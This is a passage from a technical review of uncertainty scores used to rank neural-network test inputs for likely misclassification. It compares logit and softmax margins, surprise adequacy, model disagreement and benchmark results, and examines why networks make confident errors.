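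The two exceptions matter because a tester couldn't identify them from their accuracy. XU80 classifies 93.69% of ordinary test images correctly, more than any other network in the comparison, and it is also among the most robust to attack. On CIFAR-100, a network with much lower robust accuracy, 18.95%, has a τ of 0.83. Both exceptions were trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. Two networks are too few to establish that this is the cause, but a tester shouldn't assume that training for larger input margins makes the logit margin a better proxy for them.

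Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the hidden layers preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. The slope of the logit margin would then be about the same for every input, as in a linear classifier. They support this by showing that an image's input margin correlates with how far its activations move when an attack takes the image to the boundary, and that this movement correlates with its logit margin. A limit on how steep the slope can be would not be enough to produce margin consistency. If the slope can't exceed 10, inputs at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 can still have logit margins of 0.9 and 0.5, so the input closer to the boundary has the larger logit margin.

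They also tried to improve the score for the two exceptions. They measured the input margins of 5,000 training images, kept 1,000 for validation, and trained a small network to predict the margin from the activations in the last hidden layer. With this learned pseudo-margin, τ rose from 0.28 to 0.57 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.62 for XU80. Catching 95% of vulnerable images would now mean flagging 51% of the robust ones for DI0 and 33% for XU80. So the last hidden layer contains information about input distance that is missing from the logit margin. But training the small network requires thousands of attacks, and DI0 and XU80 remain less consistent than the other 30 networks.

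Replacing the logit margin with the exact feature-space distance helped much less, changing τ by no more than 0.04 for any network compared. For these networks, the mismatch arises mainly in the layers that turn pixels into features, not in the output layer.

### Ordinarily trained networks

These results don't cover networks without adversarial training, which are most of the networks that testers rank inputs for. Ngnawé and colleagues argue that input margins may not be meaningful when an attacker can fool the network on every image, because all its inputs are close to the boundary. That is a good reason not to use the margins to pick out vulnerable images, but testers could still rank inputs by distance, since an input at 0.001 is closer than one at 0.002. Someone would have to check whether the logit margin preserves that order.

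Ngnawé and colleagues also give a reason to expect the logit margin to track distance less closely after long training. Under neural collapse, the pattern that inspired NCIP, the activations of each class gather around their mean. If the collapse were complete, every image assigned to a class would have the same activations and the same logit margin, however far it was from the boundary in pixel space. Real networks don't collapse completely, and they think the remaining variation holds the information about distance.

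Liu and colleagues include the probability margin in NCIP to capture closeness to the decision boundary. Their rankings of errors improved with longer training, which they attribute to stronger collapse. But if collapse weakens the link between output margins and input margins, the probability margin may capture that closeness less well, and better rankings of errors would not be evidence that the score tracks distance better.

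*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) offers indirect evidence. On CIFAR-10 and other image datasets, it found that input margins and output margins both correlated with prediction depth, which is roughly how many layers a network needs before its final answer becomes apparent. But that doesn't mean the two margins correlate with each other. If both correlations were 0.5, or both were −0.5, the correlation between the margins could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

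In 2019, Carlini and colleagues compared the two more directly. They ranked images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by how far an attack had to move them, and by confidence, measured as the highest softmax output averaged over many networks. The two rankings generally correlated, and on ImageNet confidence was among the measures most closely related to distance. They suggest that confidence works less well on MNIST because networks there give most images, even mislabelled ones, a probability of 0.999 or more.

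Images of the digit 1 were a systematic exception. MNIST networks classified them with very high confidence, yet small changes could move them into another class. A steep slope would produce this pattern. An ordinary network's softmax outputs can carry information about distance, but a tester who ranked digits by softmax uncertainty would still put all the 1s near the end of the list, even though they are close to the boundary.

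### Do logits keep what softmax loses?

Softmax scores may also track distance poorly when they are very high. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* that softmax saturates away from the boundary while the logits keep information about distance. They work on conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, and want these sets to be smaller for easier inputs.

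The top softmax output, $p$, becomes less sensitive to the top logit as it approaches 1. When the top logit rises by a small amount, $p$ rises by about $p(1-p)$ times that amount. This factor is 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.9999. Two inputs can therefore both have an output that rounds to 1.00, even if one is ten times further from the boundary than the other.

Saturation does much less harm to a ranking than to a threshold. With two classes, the softmax output always rises with the gap between the logits, so both rank inputs in the same order until rounding creates ties. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output rounds to exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. A tester would label these tied inputs last, so the ties matter mostly to someone searching for confident errors.

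For the second half, Akhavan Attar and colleagues propose the negative free energy, which at its default setting is

$$-F(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The logsumexp of the logits is never below the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes. It keeps growing with the largest logit even where the softmax probability levels off. To conclude that logsumexp also tracks distance, the paper has to assume that the largest logit is proportional to the distance from the boundary. It states this proportionality as an observation, citing earlier work on logit magnitudes, and does not prove it.

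The scores do not always track distance to the boundary. In the toy network, whose logits are 0 for "low" and $x - 1$ for "high", the largest logit is 0 for every input that the network classifies as "low", whatever its distance from the boundary. The negative free energy decreases with distance on this side when it should increase, falling from 0.69 at the boundary to 0.007 at $x = -4$, five units away. The gap between the logits rises from 0 to 5 over the same range. Adding a constant to both logits would also change the free energy without moving the boundary.

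The paper's evidence on distance is a set of plots for a small network with two-dimensional inputs in two concentric classes. In these plots, the free energy keeps changing with distance from the boundary even where the softmax output is flat. The paper doesn't compare free energy with measured input margins in an image network. Its CIFAR-100 example concerns difficulty. A correctly classified image and a misclassified one have similar softmax outputs (1.0 and 0.998) but negative free energies of 32.49 and 14.08. This difference may help to find errors, but the example doesn't include either image's distance from the boundary.

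*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) makes a similar assumption. Softmax usually applies one scaling factor to the logits of every input, so the paper attributes differences in how far inputs are from the decision boundary to the relative size of the largest logit. With a common scaling factor, the logits determine the softmax output, but inputs with equal logits may still be at different distances from the boundary because the slope of the logits may differ between them.

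### Disagreement scores and input margins

Disagreement is more naturally connected to distance, since a small shift in the boundary reclassifies the inputs closest to it. Carlini and colleagues tested two forms of disagreement. In the first, they trained a network, trained it further on separate data, and measured how much its output for each image changed. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, this change was very strongly related to how far an attack had to move the image. Their explanation is that further training moves the boundary itself instead of moving the image to it, as an attack does.

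This version works only for images the network has already trained on, so a tester can't use it on unlabelled inputs. To score test images, Carlini and colleagues trained on the labelled test set and then continued with the original training set. They had to continue training the same network, because when they retrained from scratch, the randomness of training made the rankings unstable. Comparing just two separately trained networks may therefore be unreliable.

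Their second form needs no labels for the inputs it ranks. They trained many networks of different sizes on different parts of the training data and measured how far apart the networks' softmax outputs were for each image. On ImageNet, this disagreement and average confidence were the two measures most strongly related to attack distance. They were also the most closely related pair of measures, so the result doesn't show that disagreement adds much information about distance beyond confidence. The exception from the previous section also still applies, since an input can lie on every network's boundary while all the outputs agree.

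### Surprise scores and input margins

No published study seems to have compared the surprise scores LSA, DSA or MDSA with measured input margins. Kim and colleagues propose that DSA indicates closeness to class boundaries, but the line example shows that inputs at different distances can have the same DSA. *Machine Learning Testing*, a 2019 survey, said that more research was needed on whether surprise can approximate a model's behaviour boundaries.

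*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) provides the closest evidence. For an adversarially trained CIFAR network, it measured each test image's average distance to its nearest training images, using extracted features rather than pixels. Attacks limited to changes of 8/255 succeeded more often on images further from the training data. The pattern held whether the average covered 5 neighbours or 1,000.

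Each successful attack proves that the image was within 8/255 of the boundary, so the success rates test the measure against a yes-or-no version of the input margin. The result suggests that unfamiliar images tend to be closer to the boundary in such a network. But the measure is not a surprise score. LSA and MDSA compare an image only with the predicted class, and DSA divides by a distance to another class, while this measure does neither. The success rates also describe groups of images, so the measure could still rank individual images poorly despite a clear trend across groups.

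### Checking a particular network

The logit margin is the best-supported proxy for input distance, but only for adversarially trained networks, and only for most of those. It also approximates feature-space distance in any network whose output weights are roughly equally spaced, however the network was trained. In ordinarily trained networks, softmax confidence and disagreement between models roughly track input distance, while surprise is still only hypothesized to track it.

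A tester who wants to use a score as a proxy for distance can check it on the network in question by picking a few hundred inputs at random, measuring their input margins with an attack such as FAB, and calculating Kendall's τ between the margins and the score. This check needs no labels. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 images per network to choose a logit cutoff, and for the consistent networks that cutoff gave accurate estimates of robustness on the full test set. If τ is low, the tester can still use the score to look for errors, but should not justify it by closeness to the boundary.

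## How well do the scores predict misclassification?

Researchers can test how well a score finds errors without measuring distances to the decision boundary. They rank a labelled test set by score, ignoring the labels, and check how early the misclassified inputs appear. The AUROC values given here for networks of known accuracy are conversions from the published scores, not the researchers' own figures.

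### DeepGini's first test

Feng and colleagues ran their best-known comparison on LeNet-5, a small network that classifies MNIST digits. DeepGini scored 0.984 on their rescaled APFD, which equals AUROC, while the surprise-based rankings, LSA and DSA, each scored 0.658.

This was a weak test of surprise, because the rankings used surprise coverage instead of the surprise scores. Ranking by coverage means picking images whose DSA scores fall in intervals that no earlier image has covered. The first 531 images covered every interval that the 10,000 test images could reach, so the other 9,469 tied, however surprising they were. Even among the first 531, an interval of low surprise counted as much as one of high surprise.

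### One hundred networks per dataset

Weiss and Tonella repeated the comparison with code they wrote without consulting the original. They also ranked inputs by raw surprise, from highest to lowest. Because randomness in training can change the results, they trained 100 networks for each of four datasets.

Raw surprise did much better than surprise coverage on MNIST, where DSA had an APFD of 92.5% and surprise coverage had roughly 65%. DeepGini did better than DSA on both datasets, with 98.2% on MNIST and 70.9% on CIFAR-10, where DSA had 61.2%.

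They also made a harder version of each test set by adding corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typos. The accuracies below come from the part of each test set they kept for evaluating retrained networks, so the AUROC values are approximate.

| Test set | Network accuracy | DeepGini, APFD | DeepGini, AUROC | DSA, AUROC | Monte Carlo dropout, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.2% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
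| MNIST plus corrupted images | 93.7% | 87.8% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.2% | 86.4% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST plus corrupted images | 72.2% | 72.4% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.2% | 70.9% | 0.80 | 0.66 | n/a |
| CIFAR-10 plus corrupted images | 64.7% | 68.9% | 0.79 | 0.62 | n/a |
| IMDB reviews | 83.7% | 73.5% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| IMDB plus corrupted reviews | 80.3% | 68.9% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

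DeepGini beat DSA on all eight sets, though only narrowly on corrupted Fashion-MNIST. LSA did worse than DSA, and its APFD on clean CIFAR-10 was 49.8%, no better than a random order. Kim and colleagues had found that their CIFAR-10 network was less accurate on more surprising images, but that trend doesn't guarantee a useful ranking for another network.

Weiss and Tonella compared all 39 of their methods in pairs and corrected for the 741 comparisons. The differences among the four softmax scores were not significant, and they were also very small. On clean MNIST, for example, the APFDs of the four scores ranged from 98.20% to 98.22%. This matters for the boundary explanation because the probability margin found errors no earlier than the other three scores, even though it is the only one that always ranks inputs on the boundary first.

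The softmax scores can still perform differently at the top of the ranking when a network has many classes. Liu and colleagues measured how well each score ranked the first 500 inputs, on a scale where 1 is ideal. On a DenseNet-201 network for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, entropy reached 0.903 and the probability margin 0.820. On a ResNet-152 network for the same images, entropy reached 0.886 and the margin 0.905. The choice of score may therefore matter to a tester who can check only a small number of inputs, but these results don't show which score to choose in advance.

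Monte Carlo dropout was less consistent. Weiss and Tonella ran each network 200 times per input and used the share of runs that didn't output the most common class as the score. This gave the best APFD on corrupted MNIST, 90.6% against DeepGini's 87.8%, but only 60.4% on clean film reviews, against DeepGini's 73.5%. Ties may be part of the reason, since every input on which all 200 runs agree gets the same score. In Liu and colleagues' results, dropout did worse than a random order on one CIFAR-100 network, scoring 0.487 against 0.560.

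### Why DSA's results vary so much

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DSA predicted misclassification about as well as DeepGini. Across their 14 networks, DSA averaged 0.878 for the whole ranking, compared with 0.883 for DeepGini, and did better on six of them. On their CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the results for both convert to an AUROC of 0.94.

One possible explanation is that their ResNet-18 is 95.5% accurate, while Weiss and Tonella's CIFAR-10 networks average 69.2%. If a network hasn't learned to separate the classes well, distances between its activation traces may be a poor guide to an input's class.

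But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Both studies include MNIST networks that are 99.2% accurate and Fashion-MNIST networks that are 90.2% accurate, which allows a fairer comparison:

| Dataset | Score | Weiss and Tonella's networks | LeNet-5 in the 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepGini | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | DSA | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DeepGini | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DSA | 0.80 | 0.89 |

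DeepGini's AUROC is nearly the same in both studies, but DSA's rises by 0.05 on MNIST and 0.09 on Fashion-MNIST. The choice of layer is a plausible cause, given how much it affected the detection of adversarial examples. Differences in network design could also contribute. DeepGini doesn't require choosing a layer, so a tester can more easily use someone else's results to predict its performance.

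A third study found that DSA detected far more errors than DeepGini. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 existing methods and proposed none of their own, so theirs is the most independent of the recent comparisons. They counted the errors among the first 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs that each method selected, then averaged the four counts. A perfect method would score 125 if there were enough errors to find. Across 22 classification settings, DSA scored 105 on average and DeepGini scored 59.

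Most of DSA's advantage comes from datasets with two classes. On film reviews, DSA found 116 to 124 errors with each of four networks. On Android apps from 2019, which the network classified as malicious or harmless, every input that DSA selected was misclassified.

Those results are surprisingly good. With only two classes, a wrong prediction means the other class is right, so a tester could reverse the predictions that DSA ranked highest and correct nearly all of them without any labels. DeepGini's 60 to 69 errors on the same reviews are much closer to what one would expect, because it selects inputs whose outputs are near 0.5, where a network should be wrong about half the time.

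Zhang and colleagues leave the implementation details to their online repository. Readers could check there whether the code groups test inputs by their predicted class, as DSA requires, or by their correct class, which would give misclassified inputs high scores automatically. However, that mistake would probably have produced near-perfect results on MNIST too, where DSA found only 45 to 79 errors, fewer than DeepGini on one of three networks. DSA had no such advantage in Liu and colleagues' results for film reviews. The two-class results are weak grounds for preferring DSA until someone reproduces them.

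### The 2026 benchmark

Li and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison of full rankings. They tested 22 existing methods and their own, DuFP, which combines confusion between classes with unfamiliarity. They used networks that others had trained and 18 settings, consisting of six datasets in clean, corrupted and adversarial versions.

| Clean test set | Network accuracy | DeepGini, APFD | DeepGini, AUROC | DuFP, AUROC |
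|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.5% | 83.7% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 77.2% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| SVHN house numbers | 95.4% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-100 | 88.8% | 86.9% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AG News articles | 93.5% | 85.1% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DBPedia articles | 99.0% | 90.7% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The conversion changes how some of these results compare. DeepGini's AUROC is slightly higher on ImageNet-100 than on SVHN, but its APFD is lower because the ImageNet-100 network makes more errors.

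DeepGini and the other softmax scores did as well as most methods proposed since. Li and colleagues ranked the methods in each setting and averaged the ranks. DuFP came first with an average of 1.2. Entropy and the probability margin averaged 5.8, DeepGini 6.3 and one minus the maximum output 6.7. Among the other newer methods, only PRIMA matched the best softmax scores, also with 5.8, but it ran in just nine of the settings. Five others averaged between 7.9 and 10.7.

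CertPri, one of those five, measures how far an input's activations must move. On clean data it did slightly worse than DeepGini on Fashion-MNIST (82.2% against 83.7%), clearly worse on CIFAR-10 (72.7% against 77.2%) and about the same on SVHN. It took 15 minutes to rank the CIFAR-10 images, while DeepGini took 0.03 seconds once the outputs were available. If the size of that movement tracks distance to the decision boundary, measuring the distance more directly did not help find more errors.

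DuFP beat DeepGini in all 18 settings, but by varying amounts. On clean data, its AUROC was 0.05 higher on DBPedia and less than 0.01 higher on ImageNet-100. The same people designed DuFP and ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

The benchmark provides almost no evidence about raw surprise, because Li and colleagues ranked inputs by surprise coverage, following Weiss and Tonella's procedure. With the 1,000 intervals used there, coverage can decide the positions of at most 1,000 of the 26,032 SVHN images, and the rest tie. On clean data, DSA had APFDs between 49.3% and 50.5%, which is what a random order would give, but it would be wrong to conclude from this benchmark alone that surprise is useless for finding errors.

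### Does performance drop on shifted data?

DeepGini's APFD on Fashion-MNIST fell from 83.7% on clean images to 54.8% on corrupted ones and 51.6% on the adversarial set. The maximum possible APFD also falls as the network misclassifies more images, so these drops don't necessarily mean that DeepGini became much worse at ranking errors. For example, if the network misclassified 80% of the corrupted images, an APFD of 54.8% would correspond to an AUROC of 0.74.

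Li and colleagues list the networks' accuracy only on clean data, but their results still limit the error rate $e$, because any ranking's APFD must lie between $e/2$ and $1 - e/2$. On the adversarial Fashion-MNIST set, a ranking by neuron coverage had an APFD of 26.7%, so the error rate is at most 53.4%. DeepGini's APFD of 51.6% on the same set therefore corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.54, barely better than chance.

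The same reasoning gives a range for the other image sets, if we assume that corruption and attacks don't make a network more accurate:

| Test set | DeepGini, APFD | Highest possible error rate | DeepGini, possible AUROC | AUROC on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 54.8% | 82% | 0.55 to 0.77 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 70.1% | 55% | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.84 |
| SVHN, corrupted | 87.8% | 20% | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.91 |
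| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 51.6% | 53% | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 49.6% | 67% | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.84 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 50.3% | 55% | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.91 |

DeepGini performed worse on corrupted Fashion-MNIST but still did well on corrupted SVHN. On corrupted CIFAR-10, its APFD fell by seven points, but its AUROC may have fallen, stayed the same or risen. On the three adversarial sets, its ranking was close to random.

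DeepGini's APFD was still 84.3% on the adversarial ImageNet-100 set, but the attacks there were weak, so the result doesn't show that DeepGini works against strong ones. DuFP's APFD of 85.1% on the same set means that the network misclassified at most 30% of the images. Half the images were unaltered, and the network normally misclassifies about 11% of those, so it must have classified roughly half of the attacked images correctly, or more.

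The accuracies Weiss and Tonella report make it possible to check how much of the drop in APFD on corrupted data comes from a higher error rate. When they added corrupted images to Fashion-MNIST, DSA's APFD fell from 76.7% to 71.5% but its AUROC stayed at 0.80, so the higher error rate explains the whole drop. DeepGini's APFD fell by 14 points. The higher error rate explains about half of that drop, and DeepGini's AUROC also fell, from 0.90 to 0.81.

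Zhang and colleagues tested a natural shift, in which new data come from a different source, by mixing MNIST digits with digits from EMNIST, a separate collection. Among an average of 125 selected inputs, DeepGini found 69 errors and random selection found 9.5. On a mixture of ordinary and corrupted digits, the figures were 77 and 14. These counts cover at most the top 2% of the ranking, but they suggest a softmax score remains useful under a moderate shift when only a few inputs can be labelled.

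### Do adversarial test sets favour softmax scores?

When Feng and colleagues added 39,705 adversarial images to the 10,000 ordinary MNIST images, DeepGini's score rose from 0.984 to 0.991. Weiss and Tonella argue that such tests give softmax scores an unfair advantage over surprise scores. Most attacks make the smallest change that causes an error, so the wrong class's softmax output only just exceeds the right class's. DeepGini then detects the near-tie that the attack created.

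They also object that adversarial images are artificial. An attacker computes these images from the network's internal values, so they don't represent the inputs a deployed network usually receives. For both reasons, they used corrupted images instead. DeepGini's AUROC on corrupted MNIST was about 0.90.

DeepGini did no better than chance on three of Li and colleagues' adversarial sets, which seems to contradict the first argument. This is probably because they attacked each image with a method chosen at random from five, and the methods differ in kind. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack search for small changes, so they should produce near-ties. BIM and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly increase the network's error within a fixed limit on the change. They can continue after the prediction has changed and give the wrong class an output close to 1. The fifth, FGSM, takes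 a single step of fixed size.

A mixture of these attacks can give a useful ranking the same AUROC as a random one. Suppose half the errors are near-ties ranked ahead of every correct input, and the other half are confident errors ranked behind every correct input. The AUROC is 0.5, but a tester who labels just the top of the list finds only errors.

Other results fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues tested an MNIST set in which half the images were adversarial and the network was 50% accurate. Labeling an average of 125 images selected by DeepGini revealed 118 errors, compared with 61 for random selection. On adversarial CIFAR-10 images, Liu and colleagues' DeepGini baseline scored 0.942 for the first 500 inputs, compared with 0.686 for a random order. But its AUROC over the whole ranking was only about 0.67, based on an error rate inferred from the random order's score.

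NCIP and TDPR, the two methods that follow predictions through training, rank all the attacked images much better. The same calculation gives AUROCs of about 0.85 for NCIP and 0.87 for TDPR, but only 0.69 for DSA.

Activations unlike those seen in training can also reveal attacks that the softmax outputs miss. The neuron-coverage ranking that had an APFD of 26.7% on adversarial Fashion-MNIST would have scored 73.3% in reverse order, higher than any method Li and colleagues tested on that set. The original ranking starts with images that mostly keep neurons within the activation ranges recorded in training, so the reversed one would start with images that push many neurons outside those ranges, which is close to ranking by a simple surprise score. However, the reversal is easy to suggest only after seeing the results.

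So Weiss and Tonella's warning applies to attacks that stop at the decision boundary. Attacks that go well past it can have the opposite effect and make softmax scores look worse than they would on ordinary data. The result depends heavily on which attack the researchers choose.

### Many errors can have one cause

APFD and AUROC count every misclassified input separately, but a tester may learn little from finding the same problem 50 times. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) argue in *DeepGD* that error counts can be misleading for this reason, so they group misclassified images with similar features and count each group as one fault. Their method chooses sets of images that have high Gini scores and differ from one another. It found up to 4 percentage points more faults than the next-best method. The order of the other methods changed with the dataset, the network and the number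 of images selected.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such groups correspond to real causes. They retrained networks on 85% of the errors in one group, then measured accuracy on the remaining 15% and on the other groups. For MNIST, accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the same group and 21 points on the others. The groups therefore seem to capture different but overlapping problems.

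Counting groups of errors instead of individual errors can reverse a comparison between methods. With one of the film-review networks, DSA found 123 errors on average but in only 2 groups, while random selection found 21 errors in 4 groups. A hybrid method called DAT, which chooses uncertain inputs from familiar data and random ones from unfamiliar data, found about 35 errors in 7.5 groups. The right method may therefore depend on whether a tester wants to know how many errors are near the top of a list or what is wrong with the network.

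### Language models

A language model that writes an open-ended answer has no single class boundary. It generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many sequences can express the same answer. If a model asked for the capital of France is equally likely to answer "Paris" or "The capital is Paris", its first token is uncertain even though both answers are right. Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about facts both spread probability across more tokens, and a score computed from the token probabilities alone can't easily separate them.

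Researchers therefore also use scores that compare several answers to the same question. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested both kinds. On one question-answering dataset, the AUROC was 0.71 for perplexity, which averages over the token probabilities, and 0.70 for the number of different meanings among several answers. The eight methods listed for that dataset ranged from 0.48, for the one based on the highest token probability, to 0.72. These values are well below DeepGini's on most of the clean image sets, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

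Some questions also have more than one correct answer. A model asked to name a large river can reasonably divide its probability among the Nile, the Amazon and many others, so high uncertainty in such cases doesn't suggest an error. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separates correct answers to such questions from correct answers to questions with only one answer, and compares the uncertainty scores of each group with those of incorrect answers.

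Even deciding which answers are wrong is harder. For short answers, *SeSE* (2025) uses another language model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether an answer matches a reference answer. The judge's mistakes can lower the measured AUROC. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, a score ranks all 20 first, and the judge mislabels 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. The true AUROC is 1, but the measured AUROC is about 0.91. The effect could be different if the judge and the model under test tend to make the same mistakes, because the judge would then accept some wrong answers as correct.

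Liu and colleagues tested two small language models, GPT-2 and OPT-125m, without using a judge. They counted an output as a failure if it shared too few words and word pairs with a reference text, so a correct sentence in different words also counted as a failure. The best method scored 0.596 on GPT-2. On the same scale, a random order would average 0.588 if 30% of the outputs were failures, so without the failure rate it isn't clear that any method did better than chance on GPT-2.

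## What happens when the network is confidently wrong?

A score can rank most errors first and the rest last. Suppose a network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 inputs, and a score ranks 450 of the errors ahead of every correct input and the other 50 behind every correct input. The AUROC is 0.90. A tester working down this ranking finds 450 errors with the first 450 labels, then has to label all 9,500 correct inputs before finding another.

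By definition, softmax uncertainty scores rank confident errors among the least uncertain inputs. If the network gives the wrong class an output of 0.999, the input ranks alongside the network's most confident correct predictions. Better calibration would not solve this. If 9,000 inputs have a calibrated top output of 0.99, the network misclassifies about 90 of them, and those 90 have the same top output as the other 8,910.

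### Five causes

Surprise and disagreement scores use information other than the network's confidence, so they can reveal some confident errors, depending on what caused them. The table lists what each score would probably show, based on how the scores work rather than on measurements.

| Cause of the confident error | Softmax uncertainty | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a class that the network never learned | Low | High only if the activations are unusual | High if training runs differ there |
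| Misleading feature | Low | Low | Low if every run learns the feature |
| Distribution shift | Low | Usually high | Often high |
| Adversarial change well past the boundary | Low | Often high | Often high |
| Wrong label | Low | Low | Low |

A digit network that never trained on 7s with a bar through them might classify barred 7s as 2s. Their surprise scores are high if the bar produces activations that ordinary 2s do not, and low otherwise. The training data don't determine how a network should classify barred 7s, so networks from separate training runs may classify them differently.

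Misleading features are harder to detect. Suppose every boat in the training photographs is on water, and the network learns to recognize boats by the water. It then classifies a car parked beside a lake as a boat. The photograph produces much the same activations as one of a real boat, so its surprise score is low. Networks retrained on the same photographs will probably learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer.

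Liang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. An input may belong to a class that isn't among the network's possible outputs, so every answer it can give is wrong. Or the class may be among them, but the input looks different from the training examples, as when a network trained on wildlife photographs from some locations is given photographs from others. Surprise scores work for both kinds if the unfamiliar inputs produce unfamiliar activations.

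Adversarial attacks that push images well past the decision boundary often produce unusual activations, and slightly damaged copies of the network often give those images a different label. But an attacker who knows which score the tester uses can try to keep that score low as well.

When the network confidently disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong and the network right. All three scores then look ordinary because the prediction is ordinary. Confident learning, a technique that uses a network's predictions to find likely label errors, helps only partly. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) applied it to the CIFAR-10 test images and found only a weak correlation between the suspected label errors and the images whose labels people were unsure about, so someone still has to look at each suspected image.

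Methods that rate how hard an example is for a network detect some causes of difficulty better than others. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) found that random label errors and examples far from the training distribution were much easier to detect than atypical examples of a known class.

Some confident errors get ordinary softmax and surprise scores because the misclassified input produces the same activations in a layer as a correctly classified one. Every score computed from that layer or a later one is then the same for both inputs. Disagreement between networks can still separate them, but only if another network responds to the two inputs differently.

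### Confidence far from the training data

Hidden layers commonly use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become almost certain of their answers far from the data. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outwards in a straight line. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes $i$ and $j$ is

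$$\alpha\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + (a_i - a_j)$$

Here $v_i$ and $a_i$ are the constants for class $i$ in that region. As $\alpha$ grows, the first term dominates and the gap grows without limit. If the gap in a two-class network starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of $\alpha$, the top softmax output is 0.88 at $\alpha = 4$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$.

By the theorem, for almost any input and any confidence level below 1, some value of $\alpha$ raises the network's confidence above that level. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical constants $v$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The toy network's near-certainty at $x = 100$ is the simplest case.

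This behaviour comes from the type of network. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, which computes its logits from distances to the training points, gives all classes nearly equal outputs far from the data.

One proposed repair changes how ordinary networks are trained. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of real images or choosing pixels at random, then blurring the result. Training pushes the network towards giving the same probability to every class on these images. In a stronger version, the algorithm first searches near each noise image for the image that makes the network most confident. In the reported results, the networks were less confident on noise and on unrelated image sets, with similar accuracy on the original task.

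Other researchers have since proposed different fixes. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) accounts for uncertainty about the network's weights, which standard training ignores by using a single set. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps a single set of weights and proves that its algorithm prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. Neither guarantee covers the car beside the lake, which isn't far from the training data in any sense the network can detect.

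Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be multiplied by ever larger numbers.

### Why image networks often do better

Softmax outputs detect unfamiliar images better than the theorem might suggest. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that they can separate images like the training data from images in an unrelated dataset with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99. Pearce and colleagues explain this by what happens in the last hidden layer. If $z$ is the list of activations there and $w_i$ holds the output weights for class $i$, the logit for that class is

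$$\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $z$ and $w_i$. Training teaches the earlier layers to respond to features that distinguish the training classes. An unrelated image contains few of these features, so $\lVert z \rVert$ tends to be smaller. The features it does contain appear in unusual combinations, so $z$ doesn't line up well with any class and the largest $\cos\theta_i$ is smaller too.

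Both effects lower the top softmax output if the class weights have equal lengths and point in evenly spread directions, which Pearce and colleagues find is roughly true of trained networks. In their simplified model with $C$ classes, the top output is

$$p_{(1)} = \frac{1}{1 + (C-1)\exp\!\left(-\lVert z \rVert\left(\frac{1}{C-1} + \cos\theta\right)\right)}$$

Suppose a ten-class network gives a familiar image an activation size of 10 and a cosine of 0.9, which produces a top output of 0.9996. An unfamiliar image with a size of 4 and a cosine of 0.6 has a top output of 0.66.

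Plots of two-dimensional data don't show this mechanism, because a network with only two input numbers has no features to extract. The obvious way to make an unfamiliar input in two dimensions is to scale up a familiar one, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem. To test the idea with images, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then ran it on 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently contained features reminiscent of the digits.

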